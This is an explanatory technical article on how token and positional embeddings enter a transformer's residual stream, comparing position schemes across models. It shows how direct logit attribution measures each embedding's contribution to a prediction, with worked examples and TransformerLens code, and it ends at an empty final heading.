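# Token and positional embeddings as separate terms in the residual stream, and how much each contributes to a transformer's output

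## How the two embeddings enter the residual stream

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text. The network computes with numbers, so it must first convert the text into vectors (lists of numbers). GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, does this with two tables. One holds a token embedding, *e*, for each token in the model's vocabulary, and the other holds a positional embedding, *p*, for each position in the sequence. GPT-2 adds each token's embedding to the embedding for its position, and all later computation starts from these sums.

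GPT-2's layers only add further vectors to the sum of the token and positional embeddings. Both embeddings therefore remain separate terms in the sum until just before the output, so researchers can ask how much of a prediction comes directly from the embeddings and how much comes from the layers.

### From text to two vectors

A token is a unit of text that a language model processes, such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. Each token has a number, and the model receives only these numbers. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. This vocabulary comes from byte-pair encoding, which gives frequent character sequences their own tokens and splits the rest into smaller units.

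Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation page uses the prompt "Hello world", which becomes two tokens, numbers 15496 and 995. The second token includes the space before the word, so token 995 is " world".

Embedding lookup converts a token's number into a vector by reading the matching row of the token table, so token 995 gets row 995. A token gets the same row regardless of its position or the surrounding text. In GPT-2 small, the smallest of the four published sizes, each row has 768 entries (the model's width), and the whole table holds about 38.6 million numbers. The position table has the same width but only 1,024 rows, one for each position in the longest text the model accepts, so it holds under 800,000 numbers.

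A single line of OpenAI's code, of which DagsHub hosts a copy, does both lookups and the addition. Places count from zero, so the line produces these two vectors for the example:

- for "Hello", row 15496 of the token table plus row 0 of the position table;
- for " world", row 995 of the token table plus row 1 of the position table.

The model adds the first of the 768 numbers in *e* to the first in *p*, the second to the second, and so on. Both tables start as random numbers, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network. The vector for position 1 therefore holds whatever values helped the model predict text, not values someone chose to mean "second".

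Most current language models have no *p* term because they use rotary encoding. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes rotary encoding as apparently the most used scheme, and *Beyond Sequence Order* (2026) states that it "carries no input-level position term".

### Twelve layers that add

Each token position has a running vector that starts as the sum *e* + *p*, and every layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. "Hello world" has two residual streams, one per token, each 768 numbers wide throughout the model. Elhage and colleagues think of the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and a layer can affect a later layer only through what it has added to the stream.

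GPT-2 small has twelve layers, and each consists of twelve attention heads followed by an MLP layer.

At each position, an attention head computes weights for that position and all earlier ones, and uses them to take a weighted average of vectors derived from the residual streams at those positions. It then multiplies this average by a matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position, which moves information from one token to another.

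An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called a feed-forward layer, processes each position separately. In GPT-2 small, it expands the position's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each, and reduces the result to 768 numbers, which it adds to the residual stream.

For the question of what happens to *e* and *p*, the inner workings of heads and MLP layers matter less than the way their results get back into the stream. In OpenAI's code that takes two lines per layer, which in symbols are

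$$x \leftarrow x + a^{(l)}, \qquad x \leftarrow x + m^{(l)}$$

where $x$ is the residual stream at one position, $a^{(l)}$ the output of attention in layer $l$, and $m^{(l)}$ the output of the MLP layer. The twelve layers of GPT-2 small thus perform 24 additions at each position. No line multiplies the stream, overwrites it or passes it through a nonlinear function.

The token and positional embeddings can remain separate terms in the residual stream because of where GPT-2 applies layer normalization, an operation that shifts and rescales a vector to a standard size to keep training stable. Early transformers applied it to the output of each block, which repeatedly rescaled the running sum itself. In GPT-2, Radford and colleagues moved it to the input of each attention and MLP step, so an attention head works on a normalized copy and normalization doesn't change the stream itself.

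After the twelfth layer, the model normalizes the stream one last time, which complicates attribution. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding, a matrix that turns the 768 numbers into 50,257 scores called logits, one for each vocabulary item. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, meaning that its unembedding is the transpose of the token table. The logit of a candidate next token is therefore the dot product of the normalized stream and that token's row in the table.

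The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$P(w) = \frac{\exp(z_w)}{\sum_v \exp(z_v)}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only differences between logits matter. A candidate whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

### The final vector as a sum

Each addition starts from the result of the one before, so substituting them into one another gives the final residual vector at a position:

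$$x = e + p + \sum_{l=1}^{12} a^{(l)} + \sum_{l=1}^{12} m^{(l)}$$

The right-hand side has 26 vectors: two embeddings, twelve attention outputs and twelve MLP outputs. A component is any part of the model that adds one of these vectors.

The output of each attention layer can be split further, by head. Implementations usually join the results of all heads in a layer and multiply them by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that cutting this matrix into one block per head and summing the heads' separate outputs gives exactly the same result. Each head can therefore count as a separate component, and GPT-2 small has 144 of them. GPT-2 also adds a constant vector, called a bias, in each attention layer, which doesn't belong to any one head.

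Elhage and colleagues write the residual stream as a sum with a single term for "the original embedding", and their own small models put no positional information into the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) likewise uses one embedding vector for the last token, alongside the outputs of heads and MLP layers. GPT-2 forms its embedding by adding a row from the token table to a row from the position table, so the single term can be split into *e* and *p*.

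The equation is an identity, so it holds for every prompt, up to rounding error. It holds even though attention and MLP layers are nonlinear, because each layer's term is the output it actually computed. For example, $a^{(7)}$ is the vector of 768 numbers that attention in layer 7 produced on this prompt, and the model added exactly those numbers. The equation can't be used to work out what $a^{(7)}$ would have been if *e* had been a different vector. That requires running the layer again or approximating it.

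No one can recover the 26 terms from the final vector alone, because infinitely many combinations of 26 vectors add up to the same 768 numbers. This matters little in practice, because anyone who knows the token and its position can look up *e* and *p* in the embedding tables without running the model, and the other 24 vectors are available during a run.

Although *e* is still a term of the final sum, its content may no longer be usable. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some components remove what earlier ones wrote to the stream by adding roughly its negative. For example, certain MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights. If a head or MLP layer did this to the token embedding, *e* would stay in the sum at full size, but another term would cancel it. Each term shows only what one component added, so describing the state of the stream requires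 summing all of them.

### The last token's embeddings and everyone else's

A language model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position. In "Hello world" that is position 1, where the stream starts as the sum of *e*, the embedding of " world" (row 995 of the token embedding matrix), and *p*, the vector for position 1 (row 1 of the positional embedding matrix). The embedding of "Hello" and the vector for position 0 are not among the 26 terms in this stream's sum.

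Hugging Face's page also tokenizes " Hello world", with a space in front. The first token becomes 18435 instead of 15496, and the second is still 995. The last position therefore has exactly the same *e* and *p* in both prompts. If the model's predictions for the two prompts differ, the whole difference comes from the attention and MLP terms. If a token were added at the front, " world" would keep the same *e* but move to place 2 and take a different row from the position table, which would change *p*.

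Attention is the only way in for earlier tokens, since MLP layers work on each position separately. Ferrando and colleagues write the output of one head at position $i$ as

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the weight the head gives to position $j$, $x_j$ is the stream there as the layer receives it, and $W_{OV}$ is the head's own matrix. In the first layer $x_0$ is simply the (normalized) sum of the embedding of "Hello" and the vector for place 0. A weighted and transformed copy of that sum does reach the stream at " world", but there it counts as part of an attention output. By the second layer $x_0$ already contains what the first layer added at place 0, and the copies become mixtures.

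The traffic goes one way. A head at place 0 can use only place 0, so "Hello" gets nothing from " world".

In a prompt of a thousand tokens, only the last token's embedding and its positional embedding appear as separate terms in the residual stream used for the prediction. The other 999 pairs can affect the prediction only through attention. A small contribution from the token embedding therefore means that the last token's embedding has little direct effect, not that the words of the prompt matter little.

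### Direct and indirect effect

Even the last token's own embedding affects the output by more than one route. Ferrando and colleagues write out the logits of a transformer with a single layer, leaving out normalization:

$$\text{logits} = x_n W_U + \text{Attn}(X)\, W_U + \text{MLP}\big(\text{Attn}(X) + x_n\big)\, W_U$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding, $X$ contains the embeddings of all positions, and $x_n$ is the embedding of the last position, which in GPT-2 would be *e* + *p*. The vector $x_n$ appears by itself in the first term. It also contributes to the second term, because attention includes the last position, and to the third, as part of the MLP layer's input.

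A component's direct effect is what it adds to the output without passing through any later layer. For the embeddings, this is only the first term. A component's indirect effect is the change it causes in the output by changing what later layers compute, which here is the second and third terms. *Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) makes the same distinction for an attention head in a model of any depth. The direct part is the head's output multiplied by the unembedding, and the indirect part is what the rest of the network computes from that output.

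In a toy example with invented numbers, the direct effect of *e* is twice its total effect. The stream is one number wide, with *e* = 3 and *p* = 1. A single layer adds −0.5 times any positive input, and the unembedding multiplies by 1. The stream starts at 4, the layer adds −2, and the logit is 2. The direct effect of *e* is 3, which is more than the whole logit. With *e* set to zero, the stream starts at 1, the layer adds −0.5, and the logit is 0.5. Removing *e* therefore lowers the logit by only 1.5. This total effect is the sum of a direct effect of 3 and an indirect effect of −1.5.

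The direct effect measures how much this vector itself contributed to the final logit, given everything else the model did on this run. The indirect effect measures how much the later layers' computations depended on the vector. The total effect measures how the prediction would change without the embedding.

The terms come from the study of causation. Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001) adds that many such effects are defined only relative to a reference value, which is easy to forget with neural networks. The toy case used zero as the reference. An average over all token embeddings would be equally legitimate and would give different figures for the same *e*.

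The indirect effect of embeddings is unusually broad because *e* and *p* are present before the first layer, whereas a head in layer 9 can influence only what comes after it. The embeddings at all positions are together the only input the layers get, so everything the layers do that varies with the text is an indirect effect of the embeddings.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using prompts that ask for a fact. They computed each layer's direct effect by multiplying its output by the unembedding, with the final normalization held fixed. For the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with its output on 15 other prompts and let the rest of the network respond. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since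 the replacement might also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts it was smaller, and outside the late layers the two measures barely correlated. Later layers had changed their own output in ways that made up for part of the loss. The experiment covered only attention and MLP layers, so it gives no figure for *e* or *p*, but it is good evidence that a component's direct effect cannot be used to measure the effect of removing it.

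## Checking which embedding terms a model has

The sum of 26 vectors holds for GPT-2 small. Many other models have no positional term *p* in their sum, and some scale the token embedding, copy it into several residual streams, or add further token vectors at later layers. An analysis should therefore start by listing the terms that enter the model's residual stream. If the list is wrong, the calculated contributions will still look plausible, but they won't add up to the model's output.

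### Where position enters

*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes positional encodings added to the token embeddings at the input from those that act inside attention at each layer. Only an encoding added at the input puts a *p* term into the residual stream.

| Design | Is *p* a term in the stream? | Where position acts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned table | Yes | Input | GPT-2 |
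| Sinusoidal vectors | Yes | Input | The original Transformer (2017) |
| Learned table plus segment embeddings, then normalization | Yes, but rescaled | Input | BERT |
| Position vectors for queries and keys only | No | Attention scores | The small models of Elhage and colleagues |
| Rotary encoding | No | Attention scores | Llama, Qwen, Pythia |
| ALiBi | No | Attention scores | BLOOM |
| No positional encoding | No | Only the rule that a token can't use later tokens | Some experimental decoders |

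The original Transformer computed its position vectors from a formula instead of learning them. For position $i$ and model width $D$, entries $2d$ and $2d+1$ of the vector are

$$\sin\left(\frac{i}{10000^{2d/D}}\right), \qquad \cos\left(\frac{i}{10000^{2d/D}}\right)$$

The vector for position 0 therefore begins 0, 1, and the vector for position 1 begins 0.84, 0.54. Bakish and colleagues replace the learned table with a table of these computed values. *p* is then a separate term, exactly as in GPT-2.

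BERT, which Google released in 2018, reads a whole text at once and predicts hidden words in it. It adds a third vector, the segment embedding *s*, which marks whether a token belongs to the first or second of two passages. BERT then normalizes the sum before the first layer:

$$x = \gamma \odot \frac{(e-\bar e)+(p-\bar p)+(s-\bar s)}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $\bar e$ is the mean of the entries of *e* (likewise for *p* and *s*), $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the entries of $e+p+s$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The input still splits into a token term, a position term, a segment term and the constant $\beta$, but the first three terms are all divided by $\sigma$, which depends on the sum of the three embeddings. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 at one position and 1 at another, the same token's term is twice as large at the first position.

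Like other early transformers, BERT also normalizes the running sum after every attention and MLP step, or 24 times in the 12-layer version. Splitting the sum exactly into its terms requires the divisor that each normalization used in the actual run.

### Position vectors outside the stream

Some models have position vectors but use them only to compute attention weights and never add them to the residual stream. To compute these weights, a head takes the dot product of the current position's query vector with the key vector of each position it can use, then applies softmax to the resulting scores. It then uses the weights to average the value vectors of those positions.

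In the small models of Elhage and colleagues, each position has an embedding that affects queries and keys. If a model adds the position vectors just before computing queries and keys, the first-layer score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$(e_i + p_i)\,W_{QK}\,(e_j + p_j)^\top$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Multiplying this out gives four parts: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. An analyst can therefore say how much *p* contributed to an attention score. The same vector has no direct effect on a logit, because the model never adds it to the stream.

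### Rotary encoding in two dimensions

Rotary encoding goes further and has no position vector at all. It rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. In two dimensions, the rotation matrix for an angle $\phi$ is

$$R(\phi) = \begin{bmatrix} \cos \phi & -\sin \phi \\ \sin \phi & \cos \phi \end{bmatrix}$$

A query $q$ at position $m$ becomes $R(m\theta)q$, and a key $k$ at position $n$ becomes $R(n\theta)k$. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) derives the score from these two rotations:

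$$(R(m\theta)q)^\top (R(n\theta)k) = q^\top R((n-m)\theta)\,k$$

Transposing a rotation reverses it, so the two rotations combine into one whose angle depends only on the distance between the positions.

Suppose $\theta$ is 30 degrees and both query and key are (1, 0) before rotation. A query at position 4 turns by 120 degrees and becomes (−0.5, 0.87). A key at position 3 turns by 90 degrees and becomes (0, 1). Their dot product is 0.87. If the query is at position 5 and the key at position 4, both vectors are different, but their dot product is still 0.87. If the key is at position 1 instead, it becomes (0.87, 0.5), and its dot product with the query at position 4 is 0.

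If the head attends only to this earlier token and the current one, whose key gives a score of 1, softmax gives the earlier token a weight of 0.47 at distance 1 and 0.27 at distance 3. (This example leaves out the constant by which real models divide scores.) The head's output mixes the two tokens' values in proportions that depend on position.

In the usual design, which *Translution* (2025) describes, the input has no position embedding, the rotation applies to queries and keys, and the values come from the unrotated vectors. The model uses the rotated queries and keys only to compute attention scores. Software may keep the rotated keys in memory for later tokens (*Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods*, 2026), but that memory is separate from the residual stream.

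Rotary position adds no vector to the residual stream, so there is nothing to multiply by the unembedding. It affects the output by changing a number, here from 0.47 to 0.27. For this reason, Bakish and colleagues treat rotary position as a matrix, and their relevance scores for it need special rules.

An attention head has many pairs of dimensions, each rotated by its own angle. For pair $r$ in a head of width $d_h$, the angle per position is $b^{-2r/d_h}$ radians, where $b$ is often 10,000. With that value, the first pair turns by one radian per position and the last by about a ten-thousandth of a radian, so different pairs respond to short and long distances.

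### Rotary variants in recent open models

*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes models that use two versions of rotary encoding. Local attention layers, which use only a window of nearby tokens, have ordinary rotary encoding with $b$ = 10,000. Global layers have a base of 1 million and use p-RoPE, which rotates only a fraction of the pairs (here a quarter). The other pairs contribute to the attention score regardless of the distance between tokens. Neither version adds a position vector to the text model's residual stream.

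The embedding terms can differ between positions in a single run. For example, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model has no separate image encoder, so it converts image patches directly into vectors for the language model. It adds a positional embedding for each patch's two-dimensional coordinates and then normalizes the result, which rescales the position term as in BERT. Words in the same prompt get no positional embedding.

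DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an exception to the rule that values are not rotated. To save memory, DeepSeek-V4 uses one vector as both key and value, and it rotates the last 64 dimensions of that vector. Without a correction, the head's output would depend on the absolute positions of the tokens it averages. The model therefore rotates the output at position $i$ backwards by $i$ steps, which leaves the contribution from position $j$ rotated by an amount that depends on the distance between $i$ and $j$.

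In DeepSeek-V4, then, distance affects both the attention weights and the direction of the vectors that attention adds to the residual stream. The model still has no separate positional term *p*, because distance rotates a vector that came from a token, and the rotated vector is part of the attention term.

ALiBi is simpler than rotation because it only subtracts a penalty from each attention score. The penalty is the distance between the two tokens times a slope fixed for each head. With a slope of 0.5, a token three positions back loses 1.5 from its score. The penalty is a single number applied to the score, so ALiBi adds no vector to the residual stream either.

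A decoder can also work without any positional encoding. An attention head averages over one token at position 0 and ten at position 9, so later layers can derive position from how attention outputs change as the text grows. Averaging a model's activations at each position over many texts can recover this positional component, but no lookup table contains it.

### Changes to the token term

A model without *p* may still have a token term that differs from the row in its embedding table. The original Transformer multiplied each token embedding by the square root of the model's width, or about 22.6 for a width of 512, before adding *p*. Google's code for Gemma 3 uses the same scaling. The correct entry in the list is the scaled vector, because the raw row would understate the token's contribution by that factor.

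BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022, normalizes the token embedding straight after lookup. This is easier to handle than BERT's normalization because BLOOM has no *p* at the input, so the divisor depends on the token alone. An analyst can normalize every row of the token table once and use the result as the new table.

Gemma 3n and the two smallest Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B, add token information again at later layers. Google calls these additions per-layer embeddings. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) explains that they combine a learned projection of the main token embedding with a vector from a separate lookup table.

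In E2B, the main embedding table has 400 million parameters and the separate per-layer tables have 2,340 million. With a vocabulary of about 262,000 entries, that is roughly 1,500 numbers per token in the main table and 8,900 in the per-layer tables combined. The 12B, 26B and 31B models have only the main table.

If $t^{(l)}$ is the vector that layer $l$ adds from its per-layer embedding, the final stream of an otherwise ordinary model becomes

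$$x = e + \sum_l a^{(l)} + \sum_l m^{(l)} + \sum_l t^{(l)}$$

In Google's code for Gemma 3n, each layer multiplies the per-layer vector by a gate that it computes from the residual stream, then adds the result. The lookup gives a token the same vector in every text, but the gate makes $t^{(l)}$ vary with the context. It is therefore better to list $t^{(l)}$ separately than to count it as part of the token embedding's direct effect.

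EmbeddingGemma 2, a model that turns text, images and other media into vectors for search, keeps the projection and drops the separate tables. Its developers point out that a token table gives no direct signal for images or sound. In their tests, dropping it improved results in all three categories, including by 0.69 points on video and 0.61 on visual documents. In an analysis, changing *e* in EmbeddingGemma 2 changes every per-layer input. The same change in Gemma 4 E2B leaves the contents of the separate tables untouched, so part of the token's identity still reaches later layers.

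Gemma 4 also has a scalar at each block (one attention layer and one MLP layer), which the Gemma Team introduced to keep activations within the range of a 16-bit number format. The model code shows whether the scalar multiplies only what the block adds, which leaves *e* the same size, or the whole stream, which shrinks *e* at every block. If it multiplies the whole stream, a hypothetical scalar of 0.95 at each of 35 blocks would leave only about 17% of *e*.

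The phrase "post-norm" is also ambiguous. BERT normalizes the running sum, which rescales *e*, while Gemma models normalize a layer's output before adding it, which does not change *e*.

### Several residual streams

*Hyper-Connections* (2024) introduced a design with several parallel residual streams at each position instead of one, and two open models from 2026 use a later version of it. DeepSeek-V4 has four streams, and *Motif 3* (2026) reports the same number for Motif 3.

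At the start, hyper-connections copy the token embedding into every stream, as *GHC* (2026) sets out. If $X_l$ is a matrix with one stream per row, each layer then performs the update

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\,F_l(A_l X_l)$$

The weights $A_l$ combine the streams into a single input for the layer $F_l$, which is an attention or MLP layer. The weights $C_l$ distribute its output among the streams. The matrix $B_l$ mixes the streams with one another, a step GPT-2 lacks, so the old contents of the stream no longer pass through unchanged.

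Applying the update repeatedly shows what happens to the embedding. After $L$ layers, its term is

$$B_L B_{L-1} \cdots B_1 \mathbf{1}\, e$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, one for each copy. In the original design the entries of $B_l$ are unconstrained, so mixing can enlarge *e*, shrink it or cancel it, and by different amounts in different streams.

The later version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (*mHC*, 2025), restricts $B_l$ to matrices with no negative entries in which every row and every column sums to 1. The constraint was meant to stabilize training, but it also simplifies attribution. Each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones, so if the model starts with equal copies of the token embedding *e*, the embedding keeps a coefficient of exactly 1 in every stream at every depth. With two streams and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, 0.7*e* + 0.3*e* = *e*.

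The layer outputs don't share this property, because $C_l$ adds them to the streams in different amounts and later mixing redistributes them. DeepSeek-V4 computes all three sets of weights partly from the current contents of the streams, so the weights change from token to token and an analyst has to record them during the run.

The last step reduces the streams to one vector. *Frac-Connections* (2025) describes hyper-connections as summing the streams, which would turn four copies of *e* into 4*e*. In a model that takes a weighted sum, the coefficient of *e* would be the sum of the weights. Either way, *e* remains a term, but its coefficient need not be 1.

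### Comparing the list with the first layer's input

To check numerically whether the list is right at the input, you can run the model on a prompt, add the listed terms at each position, and subtract the vector that the first layer received, before that layer's own normalization. The difference should be zero up to rounding error.

The open-source library TransformerLens stores the necessary vectors during a run, under names that appear in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026). For GPT-2 the check takes a few lines of Python:

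```python
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache("Hello world")

total = cache["hook_embed"] + cache["hook_pos_embed"]
gap = total - cache["blocks.0.hook_resid_pre"]
print(gap.abs().max())
```

By default the library puts an extra token at the front of the prompt, so " world" is at position 2 here. It also subtracts the mean from each embedding row when it loads the model. Neither affects the sum, but both matter when comparing the stored vectors with rows of the original tables.

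If the gap isn't close to zero, its pattern can suggest the cause. A gap proportional to *e* suggests scaling after lookup. A gap that is the same for every token at a given position suggests a mistake about *p*. For example, a model that uses position vectors only for queries and keys could store one without adding it to the stream. The library's function for listing terms would still include it, because it includes a position term whenever the run has stored a vector under the name for that term, and the gap would then equal *p*. If the gap depends on the combination of token and position, the model probably normalizes the sum.

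If a model has several residual streams, each stream should be compared with *e*. The first layer's input is a weighted combination of the streams, so it can differ from *e* even when every stream equals *e*.

Gemma 4 E2B could pass this test with an incomplete list, because its per-layer embeddings enter after the start. A second comparison covers the whole depth of the model:

```python
total = cache.decompose_resid().sum(dim=0)
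gap = total - cache["resid_post", -1]
print(gap.abs().max())
```

The first line adds the embeddings and all attention and MLP outputs, and the second subtracts the residual stream after the last layer. If a gap appears only in this check, the sum doesn't account for something that adds to the stream or rescales it between the first and last layers.

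## Computing what each embedding adds to a logit

Once the listed terms add up to the final residual stream, an analyst can use direct logit attribution to work out how much each one adds to a prediction. This method splits a logit, or the difference between two logits, into the amounts that the components' own vectors add to it. It works because the residual stream is a sum and the step from the stream to the logits is linear apart from one division. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) describes the result as a measure of direct effect, which leaves out whatever the layers compute from *e* and *p*.

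### Choosing two tokens to compare

Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a single logit is hard to interpret. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* gives GPT-2 small a prompt in which John and Mary have gone to a store and John has handed some milk to someone. The prompt ends just before that person's name. The logit is 18.09 for " Mary" and 15.35 for " John", a difference of 2.74.

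The two logits differ by 2.74, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Since exp(2.74) is about 15, the model gives " Mary" about 15 times the probability of " John" (70.07% against 4.54%).

A component that raises both logits equally contributes nothing to their difference. This removes irrelevant effects, but it can also remove effects the analyst wanted to measure. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda point out that completing a sentence like the one above requires working out both that the next word should be a name and which name it should be. The difference between the " Mary" and " John" logits reflects only the choice of name.

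The embedding of the prompt's last token, " to", could raise the logits of names in general. That contribution would cancel in " Mary" minus " John" but not in " Mary" minus " the". The second difference, 2.71, is almost the same size as the first, but its attribution could be quite different.

If there is no obvious rival token to compare against, an analyst can use the mean-centred logit, as Chughtai and colleagues do. This is the token's logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary. Like a logit difference, it stays the same when every logit rises by the same amount.

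### From the final normalization to a formula

Each logit is the dot product of the normalized stream with one unembedding vector. If $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the unembedding vectors of the two tokens, the logit difference is therefore a dot product with $w_A - w_B$. Writing out GPT-2's final layer normalization gives

$$z_A - z_B = (w_A - w_B)\cdot\left(\gamma \odot \frac{x-\bar x}{s} + \beta\right)$$

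Here $x$ is the final residual stream at the last position, and $\bar x$ is the mean of its 768 entries, which the model subtracts from each one. The divisor $s$ is the standard deviation of those entries, with a tiny constant added to the variance to prevent division by zero. The learned vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are called the gain and the bias.

The gain multiplies each entry by a fixed number, so it can move from the stream to the unembedding vectors without changing the result. *Further Comments*, a set of notes on preparing model weights for analysis, calls this folding. It gives a single direction $u$ and a constant $b$:

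$$u = \gamma \odot (w_A - w_B), \qquad b = (w_A - w_B)\cdot \beta$$

$$z_A - z_B = \frac{u\cdot(x-\bar x)}{s} + b$$

Leaving out the gain would give the wrong direction, because the model scales some of the 768 entries more than others before computing the logits.

The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so an analyst can centre each component separately. Suppose $e$ is (3, 1, 0, 0) and $u$ is (1, 1, −1, 0). The mean of $e$ is 1, and centring gives (2, 0, −1, −1), whose dot product with $u$ is 3. Without centring, the dot product would be 4, and the extra 1 would come from a part of $e$ that the final normalization removes. Many recent models, including Llama, use RMSNorm, a variant that divides without centring, so an analyst should skip this step for them.

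The division by $s$ is the only nonlinear step. There is a single $s$ for the whole stream at a given position, and it depends on all 26 vectors together. The usual solution is to take the value of $s$ from the actual run and hold it fixed, which makes it a frozen scale. The contribution of a component $v$ is then

$$C(v) = \frac{u\cdot(v-\bar v)}{s}$$

The contributions of all components, plus $b$, add up exactly to the logit difference. Freezing the scale involves no approximation here, because $s$ is the number the model divided by on this run.

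Chughtai and colleagues note that the scale $s$ varies slightly from prompt to prompt, which adds some variation to attributions. The same token at the same position always has the same *e* and *p*, but their contributions to the same logit difference can change with $s$. If $s$ rises from 2 to 2.5, for example, a contribution of 1.5 falls to 1.2.

### A worked example with four numbers

The following invented model has a width of 4, one attention layer and one MLP layer. Every entry of its gain is 1, and its final bias is zero.

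1. Record the components. Here *e* = (2, 0, −1, −1), *p* = (0, 1, 0, −1), the attention output is (1, 0, −2, 1) and the MLP output is (−1, 1, 1, −1).
2. Choose tokens A and B, subtract their unembedding vectors and multiply by the gain. The result here is $u$ = (1, 1, −1, 0).
3. Centre each component. The entries of each vector already add up to zero, so nothing changes.
4. Find the frozen scale. The components add up to (2, 2, −2, −2). The mean of the squared entries is 4, so $s$ = 2.
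5. Take the dot product of each component with $u$ and divide it by $s$.
6. Add the contribution of the final bias, which is zero here.
7. Compare the total with the model's own output. The normalized stream is (1, 1, −1, −1), and its dot product with $u$ is 3.

| Component | Dot product with *u* | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding *e* | 3 | 1.5 |
| Positional embedding *p* | 1 | 0.5 |
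| Attention | 3 | 1.5 |
| MLP | −1 | −0.5 |
| Total | 6 | 3 |

The total of 3 means that the model assigns A about 20 times the probability of B. Each contribution adds to the logit difference, so it multiplies this ratio by a factor, which is about 4.5 for *e*, 1.6 for *p*, and 0.6 for the MLP layer.

Percentages are less reliable than logits for reporting these results, because contributions can have opposite signs and nearly cancel. In this example, the token embedding *e* supplies half of the total. If the MLP layer had contributed −3.4 and the other three contributions were unchanged, the total would be 0.1 and *e* would supply 1,500% of it.

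### The same calculation in TransformerLens

Two functions in TransformerLens carry out most of this computation. `decompose_resid` returns the embeddings and layer outputs as a stack of vectors, with separate entries labelled "embed" and "pos_embed". `logit_attrs` takes this stack and two tokens, forms the direction $u$, centres the vectors, divides them by the stored scale and computes the dot products.

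```python
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
prompt = "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to"
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(prompt)

parts, labels = cache.decompose_resid(return_labels=True)
contrib = cache.logit_attrs(parts, " Mary", " John")[:, 0, -1]

A = model.to_single_token(" Mary")
B = model.to_single_token(" John")
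bias = model.b_U[A] - model.b_U[B]
actual = logits[0, -1, A] - logits[0, -1, B]

print(labels[0], contrib[0].item())
print(labels[1], contrib[1].item())
print((contrib.sum() + bias - actual).item())
```

The first two printed lines give the contributions of *e* and *p* at the last position. The third is the check, which should be zero up to rounding error.

The check needs the `bias` line because `logit_attrs` leaves out the final bias. The library moves this bias into the unembedding step when it loads the model, so each token's logit gets its own constant. The effect can be large. According to the demo, the final bias alone raises the logit of " John" by 1 relative to " Mary".

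The other biases need no extra line because `decompose_resid` includes the constant vector each layer adds to the stream in that layer's output. For a finer split, `get_full_resid_decomposition` lists individual heads and MLP neurons and puts the accumulated layer biases in a separate entry. It places the embeddings after the heads and neurons, so an analyst should select entries by label instead of by index.

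### Averages that cancel the embeddings

The demo applies the check to eight prompts and gets 3.552 from the final stream, which matches the model's average logit difference. It ignores the final bias, which cancels in the average because the prompts come in pairs with the names swapped. The bias lowers the logit difference by about 1 when John gives the bag and " Mary" is correct, and raises it by the same amount when Mary gives the bag and " John" is correct.

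This design is unsuitable for measuring *e* and *p*, because their contributions cancel too. All eight prompts end in " to" at position 14, so they share the same *e* and *p*. Swapping the names reverses $u$, which reverses the sign of both contributions. If the two prompts in a pair have the same scale, the average contribution of each embedding is exactly zero, however large its contribution to each prompt.

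An analysis of the embeddings should therefore compute their contributions separately for each prompt and list the final bias as its own term. For the first pair, the model's logit differences are 3.337 and 3.202. Because the bias favours " John" by about 1, the 26 components must contribute about 4.3 in the first prompt and 2.2 in the second.

### Software versions and capped logits

In version 3 of TransformerLens, the recommended way to load models is the new TransformerBridge, which keeps the original weights by default. With these weights, `logit_attrs` would use a direction without the gain, and TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that the resulting attributions are wrong. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` once after loading the model folds in the gain and restores the older behaviour. The older loading function in the code above folds in the gain automatically.

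Some models also change the logits after the unembedding. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, left two Gemma 4 models out of a comparison because they apply a softcap, a nonlinear function that compresses large logits. A common form is $30\tanh(z/30)$, which turns logits of 20 and 10 into about 17.5 and 9.6 and shrinks their difference from 10 to about 7.8. In such a model, the contributions add up to the logit difference before the cap.

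### Errors from recomputing the scale

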